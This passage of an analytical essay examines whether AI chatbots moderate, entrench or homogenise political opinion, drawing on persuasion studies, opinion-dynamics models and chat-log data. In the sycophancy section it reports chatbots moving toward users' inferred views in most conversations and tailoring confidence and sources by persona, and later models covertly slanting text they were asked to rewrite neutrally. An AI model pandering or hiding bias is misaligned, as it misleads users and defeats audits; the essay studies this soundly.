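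### Is 20 per cent a reasonable weight?

According to Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch justified the weight by citing persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which researchers instructed models to change people's minds. Rosen-Birch calls the weight arbitrary and objects that these experiments do not support a general shift of 20 per cent toward whatever answer a model gives.

The figure may be less arbitrary than he suggests. The models in those experiments moved people by 8.3 to 10.6 points out of 100, depending on the models' instructions. For someone who started 50 points from the position the model was arguing for, this is about 17 to 21 per cent of the distance. A weight of 20 per cent is therefore plausible for a model that argues one side for nine minutes, but probably too high for an ordinary answer. Some of the models also had extra training that, according to LSE, made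 them up to 51 per cent more convincing. The University of Oxford (2025) reports that the researchers cautioned that people's willingness to have long, demanding conversations may limit the effects outside the laboratory.

The effect would also fade. About 40 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, which would reduce the weight from 20 per cent to 8 per cent. The user who started at 90 and got a reply at 50 would then be at about 87.

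A single weight also moves everyone by the same proportion. In Walter's experiment on Ukraine, nearly 63 per cent of the people who talked to a bot that argued for the midpoint ended as far from it as they had started. An average of 82 could mean that all the hardliners moved from 90 to 82, or that one in five moved to 50 and the rest stayed at 90. In the second case, most of the hardliners would still hold their original position and could argue for it in public.

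Researchers can measure the weight instead of assuming it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) recorded people's beliefs on 65 policy questions and compared how they changed after conversations with language models with the changes in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue before giving their views. If researchers also placed each model's replies on the participants' scale, they could divide each person's movement by the distance between their starting position and the reply. Someone who started at 90, read a reply at 50 and ended at 88 would have given the reply a weight of 5 per cent. Researchers would still need a comparison group to account for regression to the mean.

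The comparison with social media also depends on an assumption about what people would do without a chatbot. Ben Tappin, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces. In two experiments he describes, on American crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but not measurably more accurate than people who searched the internet.

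Under the averaging rule, a user who does not consult a chatbot stays where she is. But if she would otherwise have read a newspaper article at 60 and given it the same 20 per cent weight, she would have ended at 84, so a chatbot reply at 50 makes a difference of 2 points, not 8. If she would otherwise have read social media posts at 100, she would have ended at 92, and the difference is 10 points. Burn-Murdoch's contrast between chatbots and social media could therefore be right for people who switch from social media to chatbots, but much too strong for people who switch from newspapers.

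### Simulated users and flattering replies

Rosen-Birch also objects that a language model is a poor substitute for a person. Models tend to be agreeable, and nobody has shown that one model changes its "beliefs" in response to another as a person would. That is a good reason to distrust studies that ask simulated users for their opinion after a conversation. But by Rosen-Birch's own account, Burn-Murdoch calculated the users' final positions from their starting positions and the replies. If so, it hardly matters whether the simulated users could be persuaded.

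It matters whether the simulated users wrote what real people would write, because the chatbots were responding to their messages. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models' predictions of people's policy opinions with real answers from the same series of surveys that Burn-Murdoch used. Some models did much better than others, the results were weak for subgroups of the population, and small changes in prompt wording made a large difference. A simulated conservative might therefore sound more stereotypical than a real one, and a chatbot might respond differently as a result. Real users may also ask a short factual question without revealing any opinion.

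Rosen-Birch's complaint that the analysis ignored sycophancy is inaccurate as stated. Burn-Murdoch writes that hardliners on both sides moved away from extreme beliefs on average "even when the AI bots know a user's political leanings". But under the averaging rule, even a highly sycophantic chatbot can have a moderating effect. If it gives strangers a reply at 50 and a known hardliner a reply at 85, the hardliner still moves from 90 to 89.

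*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, looked for sycophancy directly using simulated users and reached a much less reassuring conclusion. Language models with various political personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The personas never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it. Bisbee and colleagues report that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for extreme personas, the group that Burn-Murdoch found to be moderated.

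The two sets of results are compatible. A chatbot might begin a conversation at 50 and end at 80 after inferring that the user is at 90. Moving 30 points toward the user is pandering, but the averaging rule counts the final reply as moderation because it is still less extreme than the user's view. Likewise, a chatbot could in every conversation reject the claim that vaccines cause autism, but sound less sure when the user is sceptical of vaccines.

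The two studies reach different conclusions about how such replies affect people, but neither measured the effect. A hardliner who is told she is mostly right may become slightly more moderate, as the averaging rule implies, or she may take the reply as confirmation and become more confident or more extreme. Experiments with people have had mixed results, as the earlier comparison of validating and partisan bots showed. The question matters because sycophancy is common. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot was more likely to agree with users than to disagree in all 30 decision tasks studied.

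### Extreme on the scale, but acceptable in public

Moderation can also look larger or smaller depending on what counts as extreme. The blogger noticed that Burn-Murdoch's charts placed most Americans to the left of centre, many at the far left of the scale, and asked him about this on Bluesky. According to *Will AI Revive the Centre?*, the exchange showed that the data was designed to bring out differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position.

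This can easily happen with survey questions that divide the parties. Suppose a voter gives the usual Democratic answer to all ten questions on such a scale. She will score 0, the most left-wing result possible, although millions of people would give the same answers and her neighbours would find none of those answers shocking. A socialist who wants to abolish private landlords would also score 0, because she could not express that view in any of her answers.

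If the blogger's account is accurate, some of the "extreme" positions in the analysis were well inside the Overton window, since Obama won two presidential elections. A chatbot that moved people from 0 to 10 on this scale would weaken party loyalty more than it would discourage radical ideas. The scale would also miss changes in the acceptability of views beyond its ends, where it would be easiest to see the window narrowing or views gaining legitimacy.

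The blogger thinks that chatbots do more to marginalize unorthodox opinions than to make people agree, and warns that some fringe views may turn out to be correct. Burn-Murdoch's results give this some support. The chatbots' replies were, on average, less extreme than the simulated users' positions, so someone who learned about American opinion only from these replies would probably underestimate how many people hold strong views. But most users also hear from relatives, colleagues and the news. Whether the replies make strong views seem less acceptable depends on perceived norms, which the simulation can't measure because simulated users don't face social disapproval.

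## Mathematical models: when does a centrist assistant reinforce itself?

The averaging rule that Rosen-Birch attributes to the Financial Times simulation covers a single conversation. Someone who consults an assistant for years would repeat something like that averaging many times. Meanwhile, the developer would retrain the assistant on newer text, some of it written by people the assistant had already influenced. No experiment has run long enough to observe this loop. Mathematical models can simulate it for any number of rounds, but modellers must assume how people respond. In most of these models, opinions converge at least partly. Whether they also stop changing depends largely on how the developer updates the assistant's centre.

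### Repeated averaging

The simplest case repeats that rule, with the assistant always answering from the same centre, *c*. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. In each round, a person at *x* on the scale from 0 to 100 moves a fraction *w* of the way towards *c*:

next *x* = *x* + *w*(*c* − *x*)

Since *c* is the same for everyone, the distance between any two people is multiplied by (1 − *w*) each round. If *w* is 0.2, two people who start 60 points apart, at 30 and 90, are 48 points apart after one round and about 6 after ten.

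The share of people with extreme views falls faster than the spread of opinion. If opinions follow a normal distribution around *c*, about 4.6 per cent of people are more than two standard deviations from the middle. After one round the spread is 20 per cent smaller, so the same positions are now 2.5 standard deviations away, and about 1.2 per cent of people are beyond them. The organizers of a fringe campaign might notice this long before a survey of average opinion showed any change.

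But people also remain attached to what they used to think. A second pull, of strength *s*, can draw each person back towards her original view, *x*₀:

next *x* = *x* + *w*(*c* − *x*) + *s*(*x*₀ − *x*)

Suppose *w* and *s* are both 0.2 and the assistant's centre is 50. A woman who starts at 90 moves to 82, then 77, then 74, and settles at 70, where the two pulls cancel. Everyone else also stops between their original view and the centre, so views converge only partly. The spread of views settles at *s*/(*s* + *w*) of its initial value, which is one half here, or three quarters if *s* is three times *w*. Sociologists have long used a similar idea, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, to explain why people who influence each other still disagree.

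Even partial convergence can leave almost no one at the extremes. If opinions are normally distributed, about 4,550 people in 100,000 hold views more than two standard deviations from the mean. When the spread halves, that same distance becomes four standard deviations, and only about 6 people in 100,000 remain beyond it. This assumes that everyone uses the assistant and responds in the same way. If one person in ten never consults it, about 455 of the original 4,550 keep their views, and non-users then make up almost the whole fringe.

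### A fixed centre and a retrained one

Opinions can converge while still moving. Suppose that events push everyone's opinion up by *d* points a round, as rising rents might increase support for a cap. For simplicity, suppose also that people have no attachment to their original views. Without an assistant, average opinion would rise by *d* every round. If there is an assistant with a fixed centre, the pull back towards that centre grows as the average moves away. The average stops when the pull equals the push, *d*/*w* points from the centre. With *d* = 1 and *w* = 0.2, that distance is 5 points.

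Now suppose the developer keeps retraining the assistant, so that its centre is always the average opinion from *L* rounds ago. Once the average is moving at a steady speed *v*, the centre trails it by *vL* points, and the assistant pulls the average back by *wvL* points a round. Subtracting this pull from the push *d* gives *v* = *d* − *wvL*, so *v* = *d*/(1 + *wL*). With *w* = 0.2 and *L* = 5, opinion keeps moving, but at half the speed it would have without an assistant.

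| Points that average opinion has moved | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Fixed centre | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Centre retrained on opinion 5 rounds old | 3 | 11 | 21 |

Entrenchment therefore depends on how the developer updates the centre. The two assistants have the same effect for the first five rounds, because the retrained one still reflects opinion from before the push began, so researchers could not distinguish them in a short study. With either assistant, the distance between any two people's opinions shrinks by a fifth each round, so an assistant could bring opinions closer together without holding them in place.

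These effects are much weaker if people give the assistant less weight. If a round is a month, *w* is 0.02 and the centre is 18 months out of date, opinion moves at about 74 per cent of its normal speed. A fixed centre would still stop it eventually, but only after a shift equal to 50 months of normal change. Real assistants probably combine the two cases, since a company can retrain a model on newer text while keeping the same instructions about neutrality.

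In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind built a more detailed model of this kind. Each user has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of her values and pulls her towards it. She also learns from her surroundings, and the values that serve people best there drift slowly or change suddenly. The researchers warn of lock-in when the assistant does not adapt.

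Their equations imply that, under steady drift, users eventually change as fast as their surroundings but stay further behind than they would without an assistant. If the assistant's pull is 0.2 and it corrects its estimate by 5 per cent of the error each round, users end up 1 + 0.2/0.05 = 5 times as far behind. Opinion keeps moving here because the pressure to adapt grows as people fall behind, whereas *d* was constant.

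Tomašev and colleagues also describe "trust traps". In their model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, so a user can keep relying on an assistant whose values stay close to hers while both lose touch with the world. Such personal assistants pull each user towards her own past views rather than towards other users, so they could entrench opinion without narrowing it. A shared assistant that its developer retrains often could have the opposite effect.

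### The lock-in theorem

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether a group with plenty of good evidence could still become certain of something false because an AI kept repeating the group's own beliefs back to it. In their model, *N* agents (one AI and *N* − 1 people) estimate an unknown number, and each takes a noisy measurement of it in every round. A person's private estimate is the average of her own measurements. Her aggregate belief combines this estimate with what the AI tells her. Each belief has a precision, which reflects how much evidence seems to support it, and agents give more weight to more precise beliefs.

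The trust matrix records how much each agent trusts every other agent. An entry of 1 means that an agent counts all of another's precision, 0.1 means that it counts a tenth, and 0 means that it ignores the other agent. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. People in the model do not talk to each other, so their entries for one another are 0.

A person double-counts her own belief when she treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, because the answer already includes that belief. She becomes more confident and reports this to the AI, which passes the added confidence on to everyone.

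Suppose there are 100 people and one AI (*N* = 101), both kinds of trust are 0.1, and each person's belief has a precision of 10 units. The AI counts 1 unit from each person, or 100 in all, and each person then counts a tenth of that total, or 10 units, so the evidence returns at its original strength. If both kinds of trust are 0.11, the 10 units return as about 12, and then as about 15 after the next round trip. If both are 0.09, only about 8 units return, and the amount keeps shrinking with each round trip.

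In general, each round trip multiplies precision by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, and beliefs lock in when this product exceeds 1. Then the apparent evidence grows exponentially, while real measurements add only a steady amount. New measurements soon carry almost no weight, and the group's belief stays close to where the early measurements put it. In numerical tests, the group's belief approached the true value when the product was 0.9, but settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

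Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, because with 101 agents it requires only that people and the AI discount each other's beliefs by less than a factor of ten. They add that people may extend less trust as a group grows, so five friends can be more persuasive than a poll of 5 million people. How the AI adds up evidence matters just as much. If it gave the whole population only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1). The product would then equal λ₂, so beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

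The theorem appears to contain a misprint. As printed, the *private* estimate almost never converges to the truth above the threshold. But the private estimate is the average of a person's own unbiased measurements, so it converges to the truth whatever the AI does. The proof in the appendix uses the error in the *aggregate* belief, and makes sense only for that quantity. The corollary about people and an AI repeats the wrong symbol. In the corrected result, people's private evidence keeps improving while the belief they act on stays wrong.

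The theorem also doesn't show how wrong the group will be. It states that the chance of reaching exactly the true value is zero, which would hold even if the group ended very close to it. The average of 100 independent measurements is typically only a tenth as far off as a single one, so a group that settles on its early average could be nearly right. The risk of a large error is greater when people's early errors have a common source, such as a misleading news story.

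### A simulated group with an AI authority

Qiu and colleagues also tested the loop with beliefs expressed in words. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. One was whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. The others were population decline, the quality of public discourse since 2016, and *Citizens United*, a court ruling on campaign spending.

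In each of 200 rounds, the simulated people consulted the authority, which knew the group's beliefs, and then restated their own in fewer than ten words. Another model rated each statement from 0 to 1, with an extreme stance at each end. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, they began in two camps with an overall average near 0.5 and finished around 0.9.

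The simulated people had little chance of ending in the middle, so this result may not contradict the idea that AI pulls people there. They were instructed not to call the issue complex and to take an "unambiguous stance". The authority's replies often sounded balanced. One described Ginsburg's decision as a nuanced trade-off and not a failure. That sounds like a compromise, but it rejects the claim under discussion, so a grader could reasonably place it near one end of the scale.

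The convergence may also come from GPT-4.1 Nano itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* reports no comparison in which the simulated people consulted an authority that could not see their beliefs, and other work shows that groups of language models often converge without a central adviser. Across the 764 experiments in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), groups of models typically reached a consensus that depended little on their initial opinions and more on the topic and the model's biases. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) also describes biases that do not depend on the models' starting positions.

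Different models can produce opposite results. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), simulated people played by Llama mostly moved from the extremes to milder agreement, while those played by Gemma remained split about evenly between strong agreement and strong disagreement. According to *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), a benchmark based on human discussions of more than 100 topics found that models playing people converge more than real people do.

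### From a measurement to a political opinion

The theorem is about a quantity with a true value, but residents can't measure whether a city should cap rents. The theorem also doesn't imply that the group will move towards the centre, because the early error it locks in could be anywhere on the scale.

The model fits perceived norms better than it fits opinions. The share of residents who would accept a rent cap is a fact, and people estimate it from scattered impressions. In the earlier example of pluralistic ignorance, 60 of 100 residents wanted a cap but each believed only 20 did. An assistant that learned about public opinion from what residents said about it would report 20, and they would take this as confirmation. Residents would then give less and less weight to conversations that hinted at a higher figure.

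A well-publicized poll could break this loop if the assistant gave more weight to it than to its users' impressions. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and capabilities that models do not learn from people as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong these are. They also looked for signs of the loop in real chats.

The lock-in model requires an assistant that learns from its users. If a company instructs an assistant to answer from a fixed middle, λ₁ is 0 on that question and no evidence passes from users to the assistant. Such an assistant could still slow change through a different process, by pulling people towards its fixed centre. More frequent retraining would help with that, but in the lock-in model, learning more from users could push the system over its threshold.

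### Knowledge collapse

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) models how rare ideas could disappear from public knowledge if an AI mostly supplies common ones. He represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can invest in a sample from the whole distribution or in a cheaper AI sample, which never lies more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.

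People in this model have a reason to look for rare ideas. They get a larger reward for a sample that brings public knowledge closer to the true distribution, so neglected ideas become more valuable. They also learn from earlier rounds which source gives larger rewards. But every ten rounds a new generation arrives and takes existing public knowledge to be the full range of what there is to know.

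Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 if AI samples cost as much as other samples, 0.22 if they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 if they were 50 per cent cheaper. He describes the last two distances as 2.3 and 3.2 times the first, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

The results depend heavily on how much the AI leaves out. Peterson's default AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is about 45 per cent of a normal distribution. When he moved the limit to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. This supports the case for comprehensive both-sides answers, because an assistant that left out only the rarest views would do little damage in this model. An assistant that always recommended the obvious compromise could do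 a great deal of damage.

Turnover between generations is also essential, because without it the tails of public knowledge become thinner but then remain stable. This turnover is the part of the model closest to the Overton window. People who grow up hearing only mild rent caps discussed may think these are the only reasonable policies, and the next generation then starts from that smaller range. The market for rare ideas may also correct itself less well in politics, where someone who revives a neglected position may face disapproval instead of a reward.

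As a small illustration of missing tails, Peterson asked two now-old models to list twenty languages 100 times each. Italian, with about 68 million speakers, appeared 508 times, while sign languages, with about 72 million users, appeared once.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes a different route to a similar outcome. People who work out a problem for themselves also add to what their community knows, and AI advice can replace that effort. According to MIT, the model implies that moderately accurate AI can be a net benefit, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. If shared knowledge falls below a critical level, it can keep falling. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how readily people reduce their effort, which the original paper does not measure. This collapse could happen whether or not an assistant's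 answers were centrist.

### Assistants that learn from the people they advise

Frequent retraining lets an assistant's centre keep up with opinion, but it has a drawback in the model from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Each person starts with one piece of information. People then repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to with the output of a single AI. That output is a running average of everyone's beliefs, which may give some groups more weight than others.

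Everyone in the model ends up with the same belief, with or without the AI, so the model cannot show whether AI makes people more alike, only whose information the shared belief reflects. The paper compares that belief with a benchmark that counts everyone equally. On a political question, this benchmark could be read as fair representation.

Segregation distorts the final belief even without AI. Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and people are four times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to an outsider. In the model, the majority then has 75 per cent of the influence on the final belief, although it makes up only 67 per cent of the population. An AI that learns from these beliefs can pass the distortion back to people and strengthen it.

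Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, almost no choice of weights improves on having no AI at every level of segregation and AI use they consider. If it updates more slowly, some choices do. In their example with a majority twice as large as the minority, giving the majority more than 80 per cent of the weight always makes the final belief worse. Favouring the minority can help, but only at moderate levels of segregation.

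However, people in this model receive no new information after the start, so an AI that updates slowly is never out of date. The model therefore leaves out the main drawback of slow retraining. Combined with the model of outside pressure, it suggests a trade-off between slow retraining, which holds back real changes of opinion, and fast retraining, which feeds the AI's own influence back into it.

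Acemoglu and colleagues found that several specialized AIs, each learning about one topic from people with first-hand knowledge of it, gave better results on every topic than having no AI. Replacing them with a single general AI made results worse on at least one topic. They describe the specialized approach as preserving diversity, by which they mean diversity of information, and people still end up agreeing on each topic.

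An AI can also influence opinion by editing what people write to each other. In Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, each message moves a fraction *e* of the way towards a position the AI treats as neutral before others read it. People give weight *a* to their original opinion and the rest to what they read. When everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, average opinion moves this fraction of the way to the AI's neutral point:

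(1 − *a*)*e* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*)

If *a* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.2, the average moves 32 per cent of the way, although a single edit moves a message only 20 per cent. In simulations on a part of the Twitter network with about 80,000 users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the average bias of a single round of edits. Disagreement persists because people stay anchored to their original opinions. If everyone read everyone else equally, the equations imply that the AI would move the average opinion without changing the spread.

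The AI's neutral point may differ from the political centre. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to rewrite posts and arguments on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still tended to shift the text, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Their answers to direct questions correlated only moderately with these shifts (0.41), and on atheism the two went in opposite directions. A model that looks centrist in an audit could therefore still slant the posts it edits.

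### When disagreement survives or grows

People may also ignore an assistant whose views are too far from their own. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes "bounded confidence" models, in which people influence each other only if their opinions are within a fixed distance. If the assistant is at 50 and the limit is 25 points, everyone between 25 and 75 converges on the middle and everyone else doesn't move. The extremes keep all their supporters, but the positions between them and the middle empty out. Average opinion could look more moderate while hardliners become more isolated.

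Several assistants with different centres would also preserve some disagreement. If half the population consulted an assistant at 40 and the other half consulted one at 60, each half would converge on its assistant's centre, and the two halves would remain 20 points apart. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes a related case for variety among models. But different brands may still have similar centres. In the Swedish audit, the scores of models from three countries were strongly correlated.

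Tailored answers can even drive people apart. Michaud and Jansson (2026), in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, consider two groups whose views lie on a scale from −1 to 1. An AI can separate the groups by adapting the mixture of messages to each reader, but not by rewriting everyone's messages in the same way if both groups receive the same mixture. When it adapts the mixture, the AI blends what others say with what the reader already thinks, and it can also amplify the result. Suppose the reader's own view makes up 80 per cent of the blend, the rest is neutral, and the AI doubles the result. Someone at 0.1 then receives a message at about 0.16 and moves further from the centre.

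In this model, small differences between the groups grow when the reader's share multiplied by the amplification exceeds 1, as it does here (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). The share cannot exceed 1, so the differences grow only if the AI makes messages more extreme than the views they are based on. As in the Financial Times simulation, flattery alone is not enough to widen them. To predict whether a sycophantic assistant polarises its users, researchers would need to know how often its replies are more extreme than the user's own views.

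## Observations of real use: who asks about politics, and whether expression is becoming more alike

The mathematical models assume that people consult an assistant about the same issue repeatedly. Usage data suggest that few people do. The average ChatGPT user probably has about one conversation a month that touches on politics, and most of these are requests for information or for help with a text. Some evidence suggests that people's messages and vocabulary are becoming more alike, but it does not show that ordinary use has changed anyone's political opinions.

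### How often people ask about politics

By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Far fewer people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people across the countries surveyed did so weekly, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

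Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, report that 49 per cent of American adults have used a chatbot, but Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 13 per cent use one to get news. In an earlier Pew survey, 9 per cent said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes. Pew's two questions differed, so the figures do not show a trend.

Surveys about news miss many political questions. A tenant who asks how a rent cap works may not think of this as getting news, but conversation logs include her question. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. The largest, WildChat, comes from public ChatGPT services whose users agreed to the release of their chats. Zu had a language model label each user's messages, using a definition of politics broad enough to include help with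 an immigration form.

Political messages appeared in 3.3 per cent of WildChat conversations and 3.9 per cent of those from a site where people compare models. The share was 18.7 per cent among chats made public through share links, probably because people share what they expect others to find interesting. The true shares may be somewhat lower. In a check of 3,000 messages, human coders rejected 23 per cent of the labelling model's "political" labels, while the model missed only 8 per cent of the messages the coders considered political.

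These shares allow a rough estimate of how often one person talks politics with ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million people sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, which is about 26 each, or 112 a month. If we assume that the average conversation contains four messages from the user, each person has 28 conversations a month, and 3.3 per cent of those, or about 0.9 a month, are about politics. The table also shows the monthly figure for shorter and longer conversations, and for the WildChat regions with the lowest and highest political use among those Zu reports.

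| User messages per conversation | North America (2.3% political) | All of WildChat (3.3%) | Sub-Saharan Africa (5.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The estimate assumes that ChatGPT's users resemble WildChat's and that people in every region send the same number of messages. It is also an average, so a few enthusiasts may account for much of it. It leaves out the AI summaries in search results, which people read without opening a chatbot.

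Only some political conversations are about contested issues. In WildChat, 18.7 per cent of political conversations were about policy and legislation, and 4.8 per cent were about elections. At those shares, an average user who has 0.9 political conversations a month would discuss policy about twice a year and elections about once every two years. But 1.2 billion users would still have roughly a billion political conversations a month in total.

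Such infrequent use makes strong entrenchment on any one issue less likely. In an earlier calculation, a pull of 2 per cent a month towards a centre 18 months out of date slowed changes in opinion to 74 per cent of their normal speed. Suppose a person asks about rents once every two years and each answer moves her 5 per cent of the way to the assistant's position. The pull then averages about 0.2 per cent a month, and her opinion moves at about 96 per cent of its normal speed. The pull would be much stronger for someone who asks every week.

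### Who asks, and what they want

People at the political extremes are more likely than others to use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute found weekly use of 16 per cent among people who are very left-wing and 15 per cent among those who are very right-wing, compared with 10 per cent overall, and attributes this to their greater interest in news. If centrist answers do moderate people, they are reaching many of the people whose views could moderate the most. But simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because it could show that people who get news from chatbots hold more extreme views even if no chatbot had changed anyone's opinion.

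Forty-four per cent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, against 17 per cent of non-users, so current users may give an assistant's answer more weight than the general public would. In 27 countries, about 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news, but only 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the original source. If an answer leaves out a position, more than half of its readers may not look any further.

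Most political messages are practical. In Zu's data, 65 per cent sought information or an explanation, 13 per cent concerned writing or drafting and 12 per cent asked for help with a document. Only 9 per cent expressed an opinion or made an argument. This suggests that default answers matter more than persuasion, because someone who asks what a rent cap does will usually get the assistant's default framing.

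Chat logs also provide limited evidence of users' political opinions, because users rarely state them. In WildChat, 3.3 per cent of conversations were political, and only 8.2 per cent of those contained an explicit view from the user, or about one conversation in 370 overall.

### Are users' concerns becoming more alike?

Besides proving their lock-in theorem, Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the feedback loop in an earlier version of WildChat, with 837,989 conversations by 167,062 people over a year. They first removed 97,809 conversations with nearly identical openings, most of which probably came from automated software. A language model then listed the concepts in each remaining conversation, from "climate change" to the name of a hospital. The researchers arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch, and focused on the 2.5 per cent that concerned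 morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure, lineage diversity, compares pairs of concepts drawn at random from users' messages. For each pair, the researchers find the smallest branch that contains both concepts. Two kinds of tax might share a small branch, while a tax and a prayer might share only the whole tree. The score is

*D* = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*

where *T* is the number of concepts in the tree and *B* is the number in the pair's smallest shared branch. A score of 1 means that the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means that they are identical. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if every pair shared a branch of 100, *T*/*B* would be 100 and the score would be 0.5.

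This formula makes the score very sensitive to repetition. Suppose the concepts in a set of messages are all unrelated, so the score is close to 1. If one mention in ten then becomes "election", one pair in a hundred will match exactly, and *T*/*B* for those pairs is 10,000. The average rises to about 101 and the score falls to about 0.5, although the other nine tenths of the mentions are as varied as before. A single news story could therefore lower the score sharply without narrowing anyone's interests for long.

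Qiu and colleagues tested whether the trend in diversity changed on three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They used a regression kink design, which compares a trend's slope just before and just after a date. For example, if diversity had been falling by 0.01 a month and began to fall by 0.03 a month, the test would detect a kink even though diversity had not suddenly jumped to a new level.

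On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward after all three switches. The paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops", but the test detects a steeper decline, not a one-time fall. The result was less certain for the last GPT-3.5 update, where only one of five alternative measures fell significantly. Three others showed declines small enough to be due to chance, and one rose, though not quite significantly.

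A further analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users, fewer than 300 people, indicates the size of the change. It followed the same people over time, so the arrival of new kinds of users could not explain the result. All six measures fell with each update, but only two fell significantly. Measured against the variation the analysis left unexplained, the paper's regression table implies a fall of about 0.12 standard deviations on the main measure, 0.14 on the two significant ones, and 0.04 or less on the other three. These are small changes in the concepts that these users mentioned.

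Over the whole year, the moral, political and religious concepts in GPT-4 conversations became less varied, but those in GPT-3.5 conversations became significantly more varied. This diversity tended to fall as heavy users had more conversations and to rise among light users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that newcomers gradually discover more uses for a chatbot, and that people who find it unhelpful leave.

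### Other explanations for the WildChat result

The kink test works only if nothing else changed abruptly on the date of the version switch. Qiu and colleagues argue that other influences almost always change smoothly, but Zu found that in a later part of WildChat, American users' messages abruptly became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Conversations in other countries did not change in this way. Political news can therefore alter what people type to a chatbot from one day to the next, and the effect of a major story near a version switch could be mistaken for an effect of the new version.

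The users or their purposes may also have changed. WildChat is not a random sample of ChatGPT users, and a new model on a public site could attract people with different tasks. The analysis of heavy users addresses the arrival of new users, but it cannot rule out that the same people used the new version for different tasks. If GPT-4 became better at legal documents, a regular user might use it for more immigration forms and ask it fewer questions about religion. A model that understood requests the first time could also lower diversity, because users would no longer have to rephrase them and mention other ideas.

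Even if the new versions did narrow what people talked about, that would not prove there was a feedback loop, because a one-way effect of the model on its users would produce the same change. For example, if an update made the model more reticent about religion, users might stop asking about it, whether or not the developer had trained the update on user conversations. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare updates trained on recent user data with updates that were not.

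Another problem is that the measure counts concepts, not opinions. If a hundred people ask about rent caps, half in favour and half against, it records a hundred mentions of the same concept, and their messages would score as nearly identical even though the people disagree. The diversity of concepts reflects which subjects people raise more than what they think about them, and people could raise a wide range of subjects while agreeing completely on each.

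Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity fell. Their analysis is a reason to look for a loop with better data, but it cannot support the claim that assistants have made political opinion more uniform.

### Similar wording and similar opinions

Assistants may also influence how people express themselves. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of research on language and AI, cites evidence that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release. It also cites a finding that alignment, the training that makes models behave as their developers intend, reduces the range of concepts models express. None of the models in that research matched the diversity of a human population.

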